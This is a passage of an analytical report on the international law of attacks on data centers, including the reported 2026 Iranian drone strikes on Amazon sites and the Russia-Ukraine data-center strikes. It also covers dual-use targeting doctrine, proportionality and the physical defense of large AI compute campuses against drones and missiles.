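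Iranian state media reportedly said that the Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy operations. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that this cannot be a lawful reason. An attacker must verify a target before striking it, and if it still needs to find out what a site does, it has no basis for calling the site a military objective. They also question how Iran could have learned the sites' role by attacking them.

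The wording may be a poor translation. The Intercept took the statement to mean that Iran wanted to highlight the sites' role, which would suggest Iran believed it already knew what they did. On that reading, Iran was not admitting that it attacked without knowing what the sites did, though drawing attention to their role is not a military advantage either.

Verifying what a data center does is difficult. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to the companies that provide it. Spies or intercepted traffic might provide evidence of military use. Without such evidence, the attacker must not strike the site, even if the secrecy around it looks suspicious.

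### Can a site be a target because of the money it earns?

The United States reads Article 52(2) more broadly than most countries do. Its *Law of War Manual* extends "military action" to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". On the broadest reading, an army may attack oil that the enemy exports, even if the enemy's forces use none of it, because the income pays for the war. Defenders of this reading cite the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the American Civil War. From 2015, the United States bombed the oil trucks and cash stores of the Islamic State group.

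The case for this view is that a government that cannot pay for missiles will have fewer of them in a long war, and that bombing an oil terminal may kill fewer people than fighting the army that its revenue funds.

Most states and scholars, including Schmitt, reject the view. One objection is that almost everything productive in an economy helps pay for a war, so very little would remain civilian. Another is that the military gain is too uncertain to count as definite. A government that loses income can borrow, raise taxes or cut other spending, so the loss may not affect its army before the war ends. Even so, a refinery that supplies fuel to an army is still a lawful target because of its use.

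Biggerstaff thinks even the American position is narrower than its critics suppose. In practice, he argues, the United States still looks for a causal link between the object and the enemy's military action, and it is not enough that the object adds to a government's general resources. His example is Kharg Island, which handles about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports. American forces bombed stores of mines and missiles there in 2026 and left the oil infrastructure alone. This gives his view some support, but Washington also had a strong economic reason to spare the oil.

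On the broadest reading, an AI site that earns money could be a target even if the military never used it. The case for targeting Stargate UAE would still be weak. Its revenue would go first to companies, and only the share that reached the Emirati state through taxes or dividends could pay for weapons. The state could also draw on its large sovereign wealth funds. Destroying the cluster would hurt investors badly without clearly reducing what the Emirati armed forces could spend.

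The United States has the most to lose from the broad reading because it has most of the world's AI compute. Rezaei, Iran's security chief, came close to using that reading when he threatened to cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", as Cook reported. If economic damage is the only benefit Iran expects, the sites are not lawful targets under the majority view or under Biggerstaff's reading of the American one. An economic motive does not make an attack illegal if the site also serves an army, but Iran would have to show that military use, which Rezaei did not mention in his threat.

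### Were the March 2026 strikes lawful?

Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the public facts are insufficient to judge definitively whether the strikes were lawful. If American forces were running operations on the sites, the sites were military objectives. If nobody was using them for military purposes, and nobody was almost certain to start, the strikes were illegal attacks on civilian objects.

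The Pentagon requires its cloud contractors to store data in the United States unless the equipment is on its own premises or an official authorizes an exception. Storing military files in a commercial data center in the UAE would therefore have needed special permission. Klonowska and Schmitt think AI for urgent operations is a more plausible use, because a more distant data center would take longer to return answers, but they doubt that American forces would rely on such a site for their most sensitive work.

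Moffet and Travers call the strikes "likely war crimes". They find no sign that anyone was using the sites for military AI or planned to, and no public information supporting Iran's claim. They add that the strikes might have been illegal even if the American or Israeli military was using the sites, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers in a building full of civilian ones.

ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is closer to Klonowska and Schmitt's view. It accepts that a data center supporting intelligence work or AI targeting could be a military objective, but cautions that this does not make the Amazon strikes lawful.

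The articles in Just Security and Opinio Juris define a military objective in mostly the same way, but they differ on what the lack of public evidence means. Moffet and Travers treat it as a reason to think the sites were civilian, while Klonowska and Schmitt treat it as a gap in what outsiders know. The presumption of civilian status applies to the commander who is deciding whether to attack, using the information available at the time. Iran may have had intelligence that it did not publish. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports Iran's fairly specific claim that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If that was true, and Iran had good grounds for believing it, the sites would have met the definition of a military objective.

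When a data center has both military and civilian uses, Moffet and Travers hold that the presence of civilian servers could by itself make an attack illegal. Klonowska and Schmitt instead describe two competing views. Under the one held by the United States and Israel, military use of part of the building would make all of it a target.

On the evidence so far, the strikes were more likely illegal than legal. Iran has not supported its claim in nine months, and what is known of American practice makes the claim less plausible. But the evidence does not show that the strikes were war crimes, which would require proof of what particular people knew and intended. No one outside Iran's command has shown what its officers believed about the buildings. Moffet and Travers also use the phrase "attacking a civilian population", but "attacking civilian objects" would fit the known facts better.

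These verdicts don't apply to the first strike in Bahrain if Iran was aiming at something other than the Amazon site. The main legal question would then be whether Iran was aiming at a lawful target nearby and took enough care to avoid damaging the data center.

### Attacks in retaliation

Iran also justified its threats against technology sites as a response to the bombing of a bank in Tehran. The law recognizes reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law, but only under strict conditions. The state must first demand that the enemy stop, try other means and give a warning. The reprisal must be proportionate, approved at a very senior level and directed only at the state responsible for the violation. Schmitt makes this last point about Iran's attacks on Kuwait, and it applies equally to Amazon's buildings in the UAE and Bahrain,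 since the United States and Israel, not the UAE or Bahrain, were bombing Tehran.

The same limits apply to Iran's enemies. Hickey and colleagues write that American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5 in response to the Amazon strikes. If they did, each site had to meet the ordinary test for a lawful military target. Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to judge those attacks.

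Since September 2026, Russia and Ukraine have been attacking each other's data centers too. Russia hit two in Kyiv office buildings on successive days that month, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). One company kept its services running from backup sites, while the other had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), from Russian state media, reports five strikes in October on sites it says supported Ukraine's forces. Military use can justify a strike, but Russia would need evidence of it for each of the five. Russia's description of the attacks as a "mandatory digital detox" sounds more like a plan to cut civilians off from the internet.

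Ukraine's best-known target was a data center in the Kaluga region belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. Fire Point, which makes the drones, said they had disabled several modules of the 63-megawatt site, Yandex's largest (Xinhua, *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). Asked about such attacks, Zelenskyy said that Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centers and that "we always respond in kind" (Hyatt, *'We always respond in kind'*, 2026).

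That is not a legal justification, because Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Protocol I, which bans reprisals against civilian objects. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) presented the strikes as a setback for Russian AI, but such a setback is a military advantage only if Russia's armed forces were using the Yandex building or were about to. Zelenskyy had given a reason of that kind for striking the Wildberries warehouses, and Ukraine would need one for Yandex too.

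## What limits apply when a data center serves both soldiers and civilians?

A data center can run an air force's targeting software and store a hospital's patient records in the same hall. If the military work makes the site a military objective, the enemy may attack it. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the harm the attacker expects to cause civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Governments disagree about how much of the damage to a shared building counts as civilian harm.

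The term "dual-use object," often used for a data center that serves both soldiers and civilians, has no legal effect. The Pentagon's law of war manual and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, both classify an object as either a military objective or civilian.

### Two views of a shared building

The United States and Israel treat the whole of a shared building as a military objective. If an armed group stores weapons in one apartment of a block of thirty, Hathaway and colleagues explain, an attacker following this view must weigh any civilian deaths but can ignore the loss of the other 29 homes. Denmark's 2020 military manual takes the same position on buildings that cannot be divided, but under it Danish forces must count damage to the civilian part when that part is particularly important to civilians.

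The ICRC agrees that the whole building is a military objective, but it wants the attacker to weigh the damage to the civilian parts, and the loss of their use, against the military gain. Otherwise an important civilian building could lose all its protection because of a minor military use.

Schmitt criticized both views in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021). He conceded that the American view can permit attacks whose effect on civilians far outweighs the military need. He objected to the ICRC's view mainly because it does not fit the text. The proportionality rule covers damage to civilian objects, which Additional Protocol I defines as all objects that are not military objectives. If the whole building is a military objective, damaging it cannot count as damage to a civilian object. He also warned that the ICRC's view could encourage armies to move into large civilian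 buildings, since the civilian property around them might make an attack unlawful.

Schmitt suggested that an attacker able to find and hit only the military part of a building should have to treat the rest as civilian, while any other attacker could treat the whole building as a single target. He knew of no state that had adopted this approach. For drone attacks on data centers, it would usually give the same result as the American view, because fire and firefighting water spread damage far beyond the racks a drone hits. The approach would matter more on a campus where the military work had its own hall.

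Moffet and Travers are stricter than the ICRC, since they think a drone strike on a shared data center may be illegal before anyone weighs the harm. They rely on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. As they read it, a cyberattack that damages an entire, mostly civilian data center is unlawful if a narrower cyberattack could have disabled the military servers. This reasoning applies to a drone strike only if the attacker also had a cyber weapon that could have disabled those servers.

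It is unclear which view most armed forces hold. Hathaway and colleagues describe the United States and Israel as historical outliers in how broadly they interpret dual-use targeting, but Schmitt wrote that in decades of working with armed forces he had found many that took the American approach or something close to it. Neither counts how many armed forces hold each view.

### How each view decides the same case

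A hypothetical data center has 1,000 racks of servers. Forty racks run software that selects targets for an air force, and the other 960 serve hospitals and banks. The enemy has good evidence of the military work and plans to burn down the building at night, when it expects two technicians to be inside.

Suppose first that the hospitals have working backups, so no patient is likely to die. On the American view, the attacker weighs the lives of the two technicians and any damage to neighboring buildings, but not the loss of the 960 civilian racks, against the advantage of stopping the targeting software. The attack would probably be lawful if the software mattered to the fighting.

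On the ICRC's view, the attacker must also count those racks and the services they provide. If the air force could move its software to another site within an hour, the attack would cause a great deal of destruction for little military gain, so it would probably be illegal. But if the air force had no other site and was in the middle of an offensive, the attacking commander might reasonably decide that the harm was not excessive. The law has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military gain.

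The two views differ over civilian property and services, but civilian deaths count under both. If the hospitals have no backups, and the attacker can foresee that patients will die when doctors lose access to their records, the attack could be illegal under either view.

Who owns the servers may also matter. According to Schmitt, the Israeli military does count damage to separate civilian objects inside a building, such as furniture. Many data centers rent space to companies that install their own machines, so a bank could argue that its servers are separate objects rather than part of the building. However, Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes, by Klonowska and Schmitt, treats servers that are fixed to the building and networked together as part of the military objective.

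The ICRC's view is also hard to apply to a cloud. Klonowska and Schmitt write that it protects servers the attacker could identify as solely civilian. But cloud companies often separate customers only by software, as Hickey and colleagues point out, so military and civilian work can share the same machines. An attacker might be unable to identify any solely civilian servers, even if nearly all the work in the building were civilian.

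### Which harms count

Under the proportionality rule, an attacker weighs civilian deaths, injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects, but not inconvenience. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts after the March 2026 strikes. An attacker would have to consider this loss of access only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

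It is unsettled whether a loss of function counts if nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. For example, a payment system might fail for a week because its data center has no power, even though the machines are intact. Hathaway and colleagues want states and the ICRC to clarify that civilians' loss of the use of a dual-use object counts. Schmitt reads the rule as counting only damage, though civilians' use of an object can affect how serious the damage is.

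Experts also dispute whether data counts as an object under the law of war. Most of those who wrote the first Tallinn Manual thought the law did not yet treat it as one, a position that *The Notion of 'Objects' during Cyber Operations* defends against two critical articles. If they are right, the records that Amazon's customers permanently lost in Bahrain would not count as objects, although the cheap, replaceable disks that held them could. This result is odd because many customers would rather lose the disks than the records.

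Treating data as an object would protect civilians, but UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that it could also make military data a lawful target. An enemy could then try to justify destroying part of a shared building to destroy military data stored there.

An attacker also has to consider indirect harm that it can foresee. In 2022, the United States and dozens of other countries endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which commits them to consider indirect effects that their forces can reasonably foresee. By May 2025, 88 countries had endorsed it. The Pentagon's manual is narrower, covering "immediate or direct harms" that an attack will foreseeably cause but excluding remote ones, such as lost jobs after the bombing of a tank factory. If a hospital's systems fail and patients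 die within hours, their deaths are much less remote than those lost jobs, but it is arguable whether the manual covers deaths weeks later.

Attackers often know too little about a data center to foresee such harm. The ICRC holds that they must do everything feasible to find out. Klonowska and Schmitt note that, for security reasons, details of what a particular center hosts are seldom available. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack could do, since an attacker must take that information into account. Publishing it might lead an enemy that respects the law to avoid a site that hospitals depend on, but it would also show an enemy that wants to hurt civilians where to strike.

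### Do backup copies make an attack less lawful?

If an army keeps the same intelligence files in three data centers, destroying one does not deprive it of the files. It might therefore seem that the attacker gains nothing and that the site is not a lawful target.

UNIDIR rejects this conclusion, writing that the assessment of military advantage "must be independent of the existence of redundancy measures". Klonowska and Schmitt also think that destroying one of several copies will usually bring a definite advantage. But they add that the advantage is smaller when the army can easily recover its data, so the civilian harm is more likely to be excessive.

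UNIDIR's statement concerns whether a site is a military objective, and the two sources reach the same result on that question. They would conflict only if UNIDIR also meant that attackers should ignore backups when weighing proportionality. On proportionality, Klonowska and Schmitt's approach makes more sense, because the rule compares civilian harm with the advantage the attacker anticipates, and an attacker that knows about the backups should not expect to gain much.

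An army can easily copy its files, but it may have trouble finding enough advanced chips to run its AI software elsewhere. Destroying a cluster that does urgent military work could therefore give the attacker a large advantage even if every file on it is backed up.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's 2005 award on Ethiopia's air attacks, *Eritrea's Claims 1, 3, 5, 9–13, 14, 21, 25 & 26*, held that military advantage can be understood only in the context of the operations as a whole. An attacker that means to destroy all three copies can therefore argue that each strike contributes to a much larger gain than a single strike would bring, but it would then have to count the civilian harm at all three sites as well.

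### What the attacker must do to limit the harm

Even an attack that passes the proportionality test is unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have achieved the same result with less civilian harm. Feasible means practically possible in wartime. For example, an attacker can strike when few people are in the building. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition normally scheduled attacks on known dual-use facilities at night for this reason.

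The two views of a shared building also lead to different duties. On the American view, the attacker has to protect people and neighboring property but need not try to save the civilian servers. On the ICRC's view, the attacker has to consider ways of sparing those servers. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest a cyber operation that blocks the army's access to its data, or a strike on only the part of the building that holds the military servers. An attacker with accurate weapons might also hit the transformers outside, which would stop the civilian services too but could leave the machines and data intact.

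A warning before an attack can save the people inside a building. In May 2021, Israel warned the occupants of a 12-story tower in Gaza an hour before destroying it, and everyone got out. The tower contained apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, and Israel said Hamas was using it too. An hour would be enough to evacuate a data center, but not for most customers to copy their data. An army relying on the data center could also use the warning to move its own work elsewhere.

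An attacker that aims at a lawful target and misses can also break the rules. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb the airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs around a school instead. Ethiopia counted 53 civilian deaths. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit the neighborhood, but still held it liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. The commission also held against Eritrea its failure to produce evidence that could have explained the error. Iran could face the same problem over its first strike in Bahrain if the drone damaged the Amazon site by accident, because only Iran knows what the drone was meant to hit.

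### Keeping military and civilian work apart

The army using a data center must also take passive precautions, which are feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from enemy attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt describe several that it could take with its computing.

The safest option for an army is to stay out of civilian data centers altogether. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents and operational plans in a separate military center, so North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data. An army that needs a commercial provider can ask for isolated equipment. Amazon, for example, makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon that can operate away from the company's civilian sites. If that is impossible, an army can at least avoid buildings that host systems for hospitals and banks. A site that hosts video games alongside military software would still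 be exposed, but losing it would be much less dangerous for civilians.

Separating military and civilian work within a building helps only if the separation is physical. Passwords and virtual partitions can keep one customer out of another's files, but they don't protect against a fire. Hickey and colleagues also suggest labeling military work so that a company knows where that work is running. They doubt that full separation is currently feasible for many companies, for instance when a government buys the same commercial service as everyone else.

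Armies have reasons not to separate their computing from civilian computing. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it storage and advanced chips it could not get from state-owned centers alone. An attack on a purely military data center is also easier to justify, because the attacker has few civilian servers to take into account. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share civilian clouds risk using the population as a "digital shield".

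W. Hays Parks, an influential lawyer for the U.S. Army, argued in 1990 that when a defender mixes military and civilian uses, the defender and the civilians themselves are mainly responsible for civilian casualties. Hathaway and colleagues consider this incompatible with the law. The better reading is that each side has its own duties. An army that runs its software in the same data center as a hospital's records may be breaking the law, but its enemy must still weigh the expected harm to patients before attacking.

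### Who has to separate them

A single site may involve a host state, a foreign army and a private company, and the sources differ on who is responsible for separating civilian and military uses. Moffet and Travers argue that states must physically separate civilian data centers from military ones, just as they should not build a munitions factory in a residential area. SMEX wants governments, data center operators and the companies that rent from them to share the responsibility. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires strict physical separation and who would have to carry it out.

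The existing rule does not seem to impose an absolute duty to separate military and civilian systems. It requires only what is feasible and allows an army to consider the success of its operations. Still, an army would struggle to justify choosing a building full of hospital records if it could have rented space in an isolated one at little extra cost.

The rule also covers only civilians under a party's control, which makes responsibility unclear when an army uses computers abroad. If American forces rented servers in the UAE, the United States would control its own software but not the Emirati clinics using the same building. The UAE would control the clinics but might not know what the Americans were running. The company renting out the servers might be the only one that knew where both the military and clinic systems were. But the law of armed conflict mainly binds states, so a company's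 duty to separate the two would usually have to come from its contract or national law.

### Staff and neutral countries

Engineers and technicians at a data center are civilians, even if the building is a lawful target. An enemy may attack the building if the expected harm to them is not excessive, but it must not target them. They lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

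Under the ICRC's test, an act must meet three requirements to count as direct participation in hostilities. It must be likely to weaken one side militarily, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, or be part of a coordinated operation that does. It must also be designed to support one side at the other's expense.

A technician who repairs the cooling in a shared data center would probably not meet the test, since many steps separate a working chiller from a missile strike. An engineer carrying out a cyberattack for an army probably would. People who refine AI models for identifying targets are a harder case, and Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy might claim they meet the test too. UNIDIR expects that armies may need company engineers near the front line to keep equipment running, which would put them in more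 danger whatever their legal status.

Military data can also be stored in a country that is not at war. Neutral territory is inviolable, and the UN Charter restricts the use of force against any state. Destroying a data center in a neutral country could therefore be an illegal attack on that country, even if the data center met every condition for a military objective. The attack could also bring the country into the war, which is why UNIDIR warns that armies' use of foreign clouds could widen conflicts.

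In return, neutral states must not let either side use their territory as a base. However, a Hague convention of 1907 does not require them to stop the warring sides from using telegraph and telephone cables, as long as they treat both sides equally. A neutral government could argue that a cloud is a modern cable, but the comparison is weak for a data center used to analyze satellite images and pick out targets, because a cable only carries messages. Some governments hold that if a neutral state knows about such use and does nothing, the other side may act against the site. Others reject that exception or interpret it very narrowly.

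### How tribunals have treated power plants

No international court has ruled on an attack on a data center. The closest precedents concern power plants, which also serve both soldiers and civilians.

On May 28, 2000, two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on Eritrea's Hirgigo power station, near the port of Massawa. The plant was almost finished and still being tested. Eritrea told the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission that its defense ministry used no more than 4 percent of the country's non-military power supply, and that its forces had their own generators.

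A majority of the commission nevertheless found the plant to be a lawful target. It reasoned that power stations usually qualify because a state at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. Hirgigo was also going to replace the aging plant supplying Massawa, which had a naval base. The majority allowed an exception for a power station that is cut off from the general grid and serves only humanitarian purposes, such as medical facilities. In a footnote that supports the American view of dual-use objects, the commission added that damage to the plant raised no question of proportionality because the plant was a military objective.

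An attacker could cite Hirgigo to argue that a 4 percent military share is enough to make a data center a target, but the comparison is imperfect because any power station on a grid can help supply a naval base, while a given server hall may never do any military work. The commission's exception for power stations that are separate from the general grid and serve only humanitarian purposes suggests that a data center reserved for hospitals would have strong legal protection.

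In the same award, the commission found that Ethiopia had acted illegally when it tried to bomb a reservoir that supplied the city of Assab with drinking water. Ethiopia said Eritrean troops also drank from it. The attacks did no lasting damage, but the commission found them illegal because Ethiopia had tried to deprive Eritrea of water that civilians needed to survive. Moffet and Travers suggest that similar protection might cover data centers that run water or desalination systems. The ruling would help them only in part, since it concerned attacks specifically meant to deny people water. An attacker that wanted to destroy military servers in the same building would not have that purpose, though it would still have to weigh the effect on the water supply.

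The International Criminal Court has taken a stricter approach to Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid. In March 2024, it issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June, it issued warrants for former defense minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. The allegations include directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians. The judges reasoned that even where a power installation was a military objective, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. Their reasoning carries less authority than a verdict, because a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime.

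Mark Lattimer, who runs the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, argues in Articles of War's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that the American view could put commanders at legal risk. The International Criminal Court has held that an attack can be a crime against civilians even if it also had a military target. When an attack does far more civilian damage than its stated aim can explain, judges may infer that civilians were the real target. A commander who never weighed the damage to a building's civilian parts would have little evidence to rebut that inference. If Iran struck a shared data center after Rezaei's promise of an economic crisis, prosecutors could also cite his words as evidence that civilian losses were part of the purpose, even if the site had a military tenant.

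### Has the idea of dual use put civilians in more danger?

Hathaway, a professor at Yale Law School, and her colleagues argue that calling objects dual-use has made people suspicious of homes, schools and power stations and more willing to accept their destruction. They think the label ought to make armies more careful, since it acknowledges that civilians rely on the object. Each war has also set a precedent for the next, and Russia and other rivals of the United States have adopted justifications that American lawyers developed.

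The study's main data come from the American-led air war against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. The researchers collected the coalition's press releases from October 2014 to December 2018 and extracted 32,376 targets from 9,611 entries. They sorted these into one military category and fourteen dual-use ones, including vehicles, homes, oil facilities, banks and telecommunications. Military personnel, equipment and facilities were the most common targets, but the coalition also reported many strikes on dual-use objects. In Mosul, it hit all five main bridges.

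According to the study, press releases understate the problem because they usually describe a target only by its military use. They mention no strikes on schools or medical facilities, though reporting on the ground found that the coalition had hit both. They also leave out the March 2017 bombing of Syria's largest dam, at Tabqa, which was on the coalition's own no-strike list. Three 2,000-pound bombs started a fire in the dam's control room and disabled equipment, and the water behind the dam began to rise.

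This is good evidence that American forces often struck objects civilians used and sometimes knew little about that use. The evidence that the practice has grown is weaker. The data cover only one war, so that claim depends on the study's history of earlier conflicts, which does not count targets in the same way. The figures also do not show how many of the strikes were illegal. The Islamic State group governed cities and used the buildings there, so an army fighting it would have hit many dual-use objects even under strict rules.

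Four years before the study appeared, Schmitt had argued much of the opposing case, that fighters would have more reason to hide in buildings with civilian uses if the law counted every such use. Some American officials have also seen drawbacks in restraint. After the 1999 war over Kosovo, the General Accounting Office, which audits the U.S. government for Congress, argued in a review that limits on bombing roads, bridges and fuel stores had made the war longer than necessary. A longer war can kill more civilians than the restraint saves, although the office could not show what heavier bombing would have done.

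Hathaway and her colleagues point to an inconsistency in the American position. The Pentagon's manual describes power stations as generally important enough to be military objectives, but in November 2022 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called Russia's deliberate attacks on Ukraine's civilian grid a war crime. The two positions are compatible if the lawfulness of each strike depends on its facts, since Milley was also objecting to excessive harm. But the United States weakened its case in 2026 when, as Lattimer notes, it threatened Iran's power plants and bridges in general terms. A government will find it harder to object to attacks on its companies' data centers if it has treated whole classes of civilian infrastructure as targets.

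## Can a large AI site be protected from drones and missiles?

The law did not prevent Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centers, so owners also have to consider physical protection. Air defenses can stop most incoming drones and missiles, and concrete, spare equipment and distance between sites can limit the damage from the rest. But these measures do not make a gigawatt campus safe from a state willing to keep attacking it.

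### Why hiding the site does not work

The UAE-US AI Campus was to cover 10 square miles of desert. The chief executive of Khazna, the G42 company building it, gave that figure at a trade fair, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). A smaller site would still need high-voltage lines, which lead to its substations, and would still give off heat that infrared sensors can detect from orbit.

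Anyone can follow the construction online. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* uses satellite images to date the start of land clearing to June 9, 2025, and shows the first two buildings partly complete that November. It projects 200 megawatts of computing by December 2026 and the full gigawatt in early 2028.

A building cannot move, so an attacker needs to find it only once. Camouflage might hide which hall or transformer matters most, but it does nothing against a drone flying to fixed coordinates.

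### How much the UAE intercepted

By March 10, 2026, the UAE had detected 1,475 Iranian drones and intercepted 1,385 of them, or 94 percent, according to Emirati defense ministry figures reported in Hit 96.7's *UAE intercepts 8 ballistic missiles, 26 drones on Tuesday*. The other 90 fell inside the country. Air defenses destroyed 241 of 262 ballistic missiles, while 19 fell into the sea and two landed on Emirati territory. The UAE also destroyed all eight cruise missiles it detected.

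The later totals are larger but less informative, because they count weapons "engaged". Nukta (2026) puts the March 11 total at 1,514 drones. That equals the 1,475 detected through March 10 plus the 39 engaged on March 11, so "engaged" must include drones that got through. By May 10 the total was 2,265 drones, 551 ballistic missiles and 29 cruise missiles, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defence systems engage 2 UAVs launched from Iran on Sunday* (2026). Tel Aviv University's Elrom Center treats a similar total as interceptions, but the ministry's March figures suggest that the true number was lower. The UAE intercepted another Iranian drone on August 31, so the May total is not final (Naharnet's *UAE says it intercepted Iranian drone over its territorial waters* (2026)).

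Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, called the UAE's early interception rate of about 92 percent "extraordinary" in a post on X quoted by Middle East Eye. In the first two days, the UAE stopped 506 of 541 drones. Two of the 35 it missed put two Amazon facilities out of service.

### Why a high interception rate may not be enough

Suppose defenders stop each drone independently with probability q. They stop all n drones in a raid with probability qⁿ, so at least one gets through with probability 1 − qⁿ. If q is 0.95 and n is 20, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 percent.

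| Share of drones stopped | 5 drones sent | 20 drones sent | 100 drones sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 95 percent | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99 percent | 5% | 18% | 63% |

*Chance that at least one drone gets through*

Defenders would have to stop about 99.5 percent of drones to keep the chance of any getting through in a 20-drone attack below 10 percent. No country has published an interception rate that high against drones over a long campaign.

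The assumption of independence is rarely quite true. Defenders have a limited number of weapons ready to fire, so the last drones in a large raid may meet less resistance than the first, in which case the formula understates the danger. The formula can also overstate the chance that any drone gets through, because some failures affect the whole defense at once. Suppose the defenses stop every drone in 95 raids out of 100, but the radar is down in the other five and all 20 drones get through. The average interception rate is still 95 percent, but the chance that any drone gets through in a given raid is only 5 percent.

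The formula also gives the number of drones that get through, not the number of buildings destroyed. A Shahed-136, the long-range drone Iran has used most, carries a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms, which can wreck a transformer or start a fire but will not flatten a building that draws 100 megawatts. Still, a fire and the water used to put it out can close a data center for months, as the damage to Amazon's sites shows.

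### The price and supply of interceptors

A Shahed-136 costs Iran about $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). The newest Patriot missile costs about $4.2 million, judging by US budget figures in Militarnyi's *The Cost of Interception*. War on the Rocks estimates a cost ratio of 100 to 1 to 230 to 1 in the attacker's favor. The higher figure applies when defenders fire two missiles at each drone.

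Grieco estimated a smaller gap between what the UAE and Iran actually spent. She assumed each interceptor cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, which puts the UAE's bill for intercepting those 506 drones at $253 million to $759 million. That was 20 to 30 times what Iran had spent on the drones it launched, according to Black Country Radio's *Iran war the US is burning through ammo*.

Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* objects to this way of counting and instead compares an interceptor's price with the loss it prevents, such as a $2.5 billion destroyer. The same argument applies to AI sites. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings of Stargate UAE will cost $7.6 billion including chips, or $3.8 billion each. Two Patriot interceptors cost about $8 million, or 0.2 percent of the cost of one building, so firing them makes sense if the drone would otherwise do more than $8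 million of damage on average.

The objection is about price, but supply is the harder problem. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann estimated that defenders fired about 410 interceptors at the 165 ballistic missiles of the first two days. If American units in the UAE fired half of them, as he assumed, the UAE would have used 20 to 40 percent of its own stock, according to Hvylya's *Burned Through 40% of Interceptor Stockpiles*. At that pace the stock would have lasted five to ten days. The estimate is rough because nobody outside the government knows how many interceptors the UAE had bought.

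Interceptors are slow to replace. The U.S. Army's latest contract covers 1,970 of the newest Patriot interceptors over three fiscal years, and some of them will go to foreign customers. If the 410 interceptors had all been of this kind, two days of fighting would have used up about a fifth of the order. By April the United States had fired nearly half of its Patriot stockpile, according to an analysis cited by War on the Rocks. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports no apparent drop in Iran's ballistic missile attacks on the UAE between the third day of the war and March 17.

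Defenders can save Patriots for ballistic missiles if they have a cheaper weapon against drones, which made up more than 80 percent of the threats to the UAE before the April ceasefire. ORF Middle East's *Rewriting the Missile Math* describes small interceptor drones that cost $800 to $3,000. In April 2026 Ukraine signed a ten-year agreement to share the technology with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. Ukrainian operators, who have a commercial interest in the technology, claim to hit 97 percent of incoming Shaheds. Even at that rate, a raid of 20 drones would have a 46 percent chance of getting at least one through.

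The interceptors' low price matters more than their claimed accuracy, because defenders can afford several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of success, three attempts stop more than 99 percent of drones. Those three attempts cost at most $9,000, less than the drone they destroy. These interceptors are the most promising development for defending a fixed site, but they are far too slow to stop ballistic missiles.

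Jamming is cheaper still per drone, because it uses no ammunition. It blocks the satellite signals a drone navigates by, or the radio link to its operator. Some drones carry antennas that resist jamming, and others can switch to sensors that track their own motion. These sensors become less accurate over time, but a data center is large enough that the drone may still hit it. Jamming can also disrupt airliners and ships, and a drone that loses its way can still cause damage where it crashes.

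### Reinforced concrete

Concrete walls and roofs protect against fragments, nearby explosions and, if they are thick enough, a direct hit by a small drone. Ukraine has put concrete shelters around many of its transformers for this reason. But few commercial buildings could withstand a ballistic missile that carries half a tonne of explosives.

A large data center is hard to protect mainly because it cannot be fully enclosed. Its generators need air and exhaust pipes, and its cooling plant has to release heat outdoors. Builders can put walls around this equipment and screens above it, but air must still flow through. The transformers also need power lines from outside. If the data hall is well hardened, an attacker will probably aim at whatever remains exposed.

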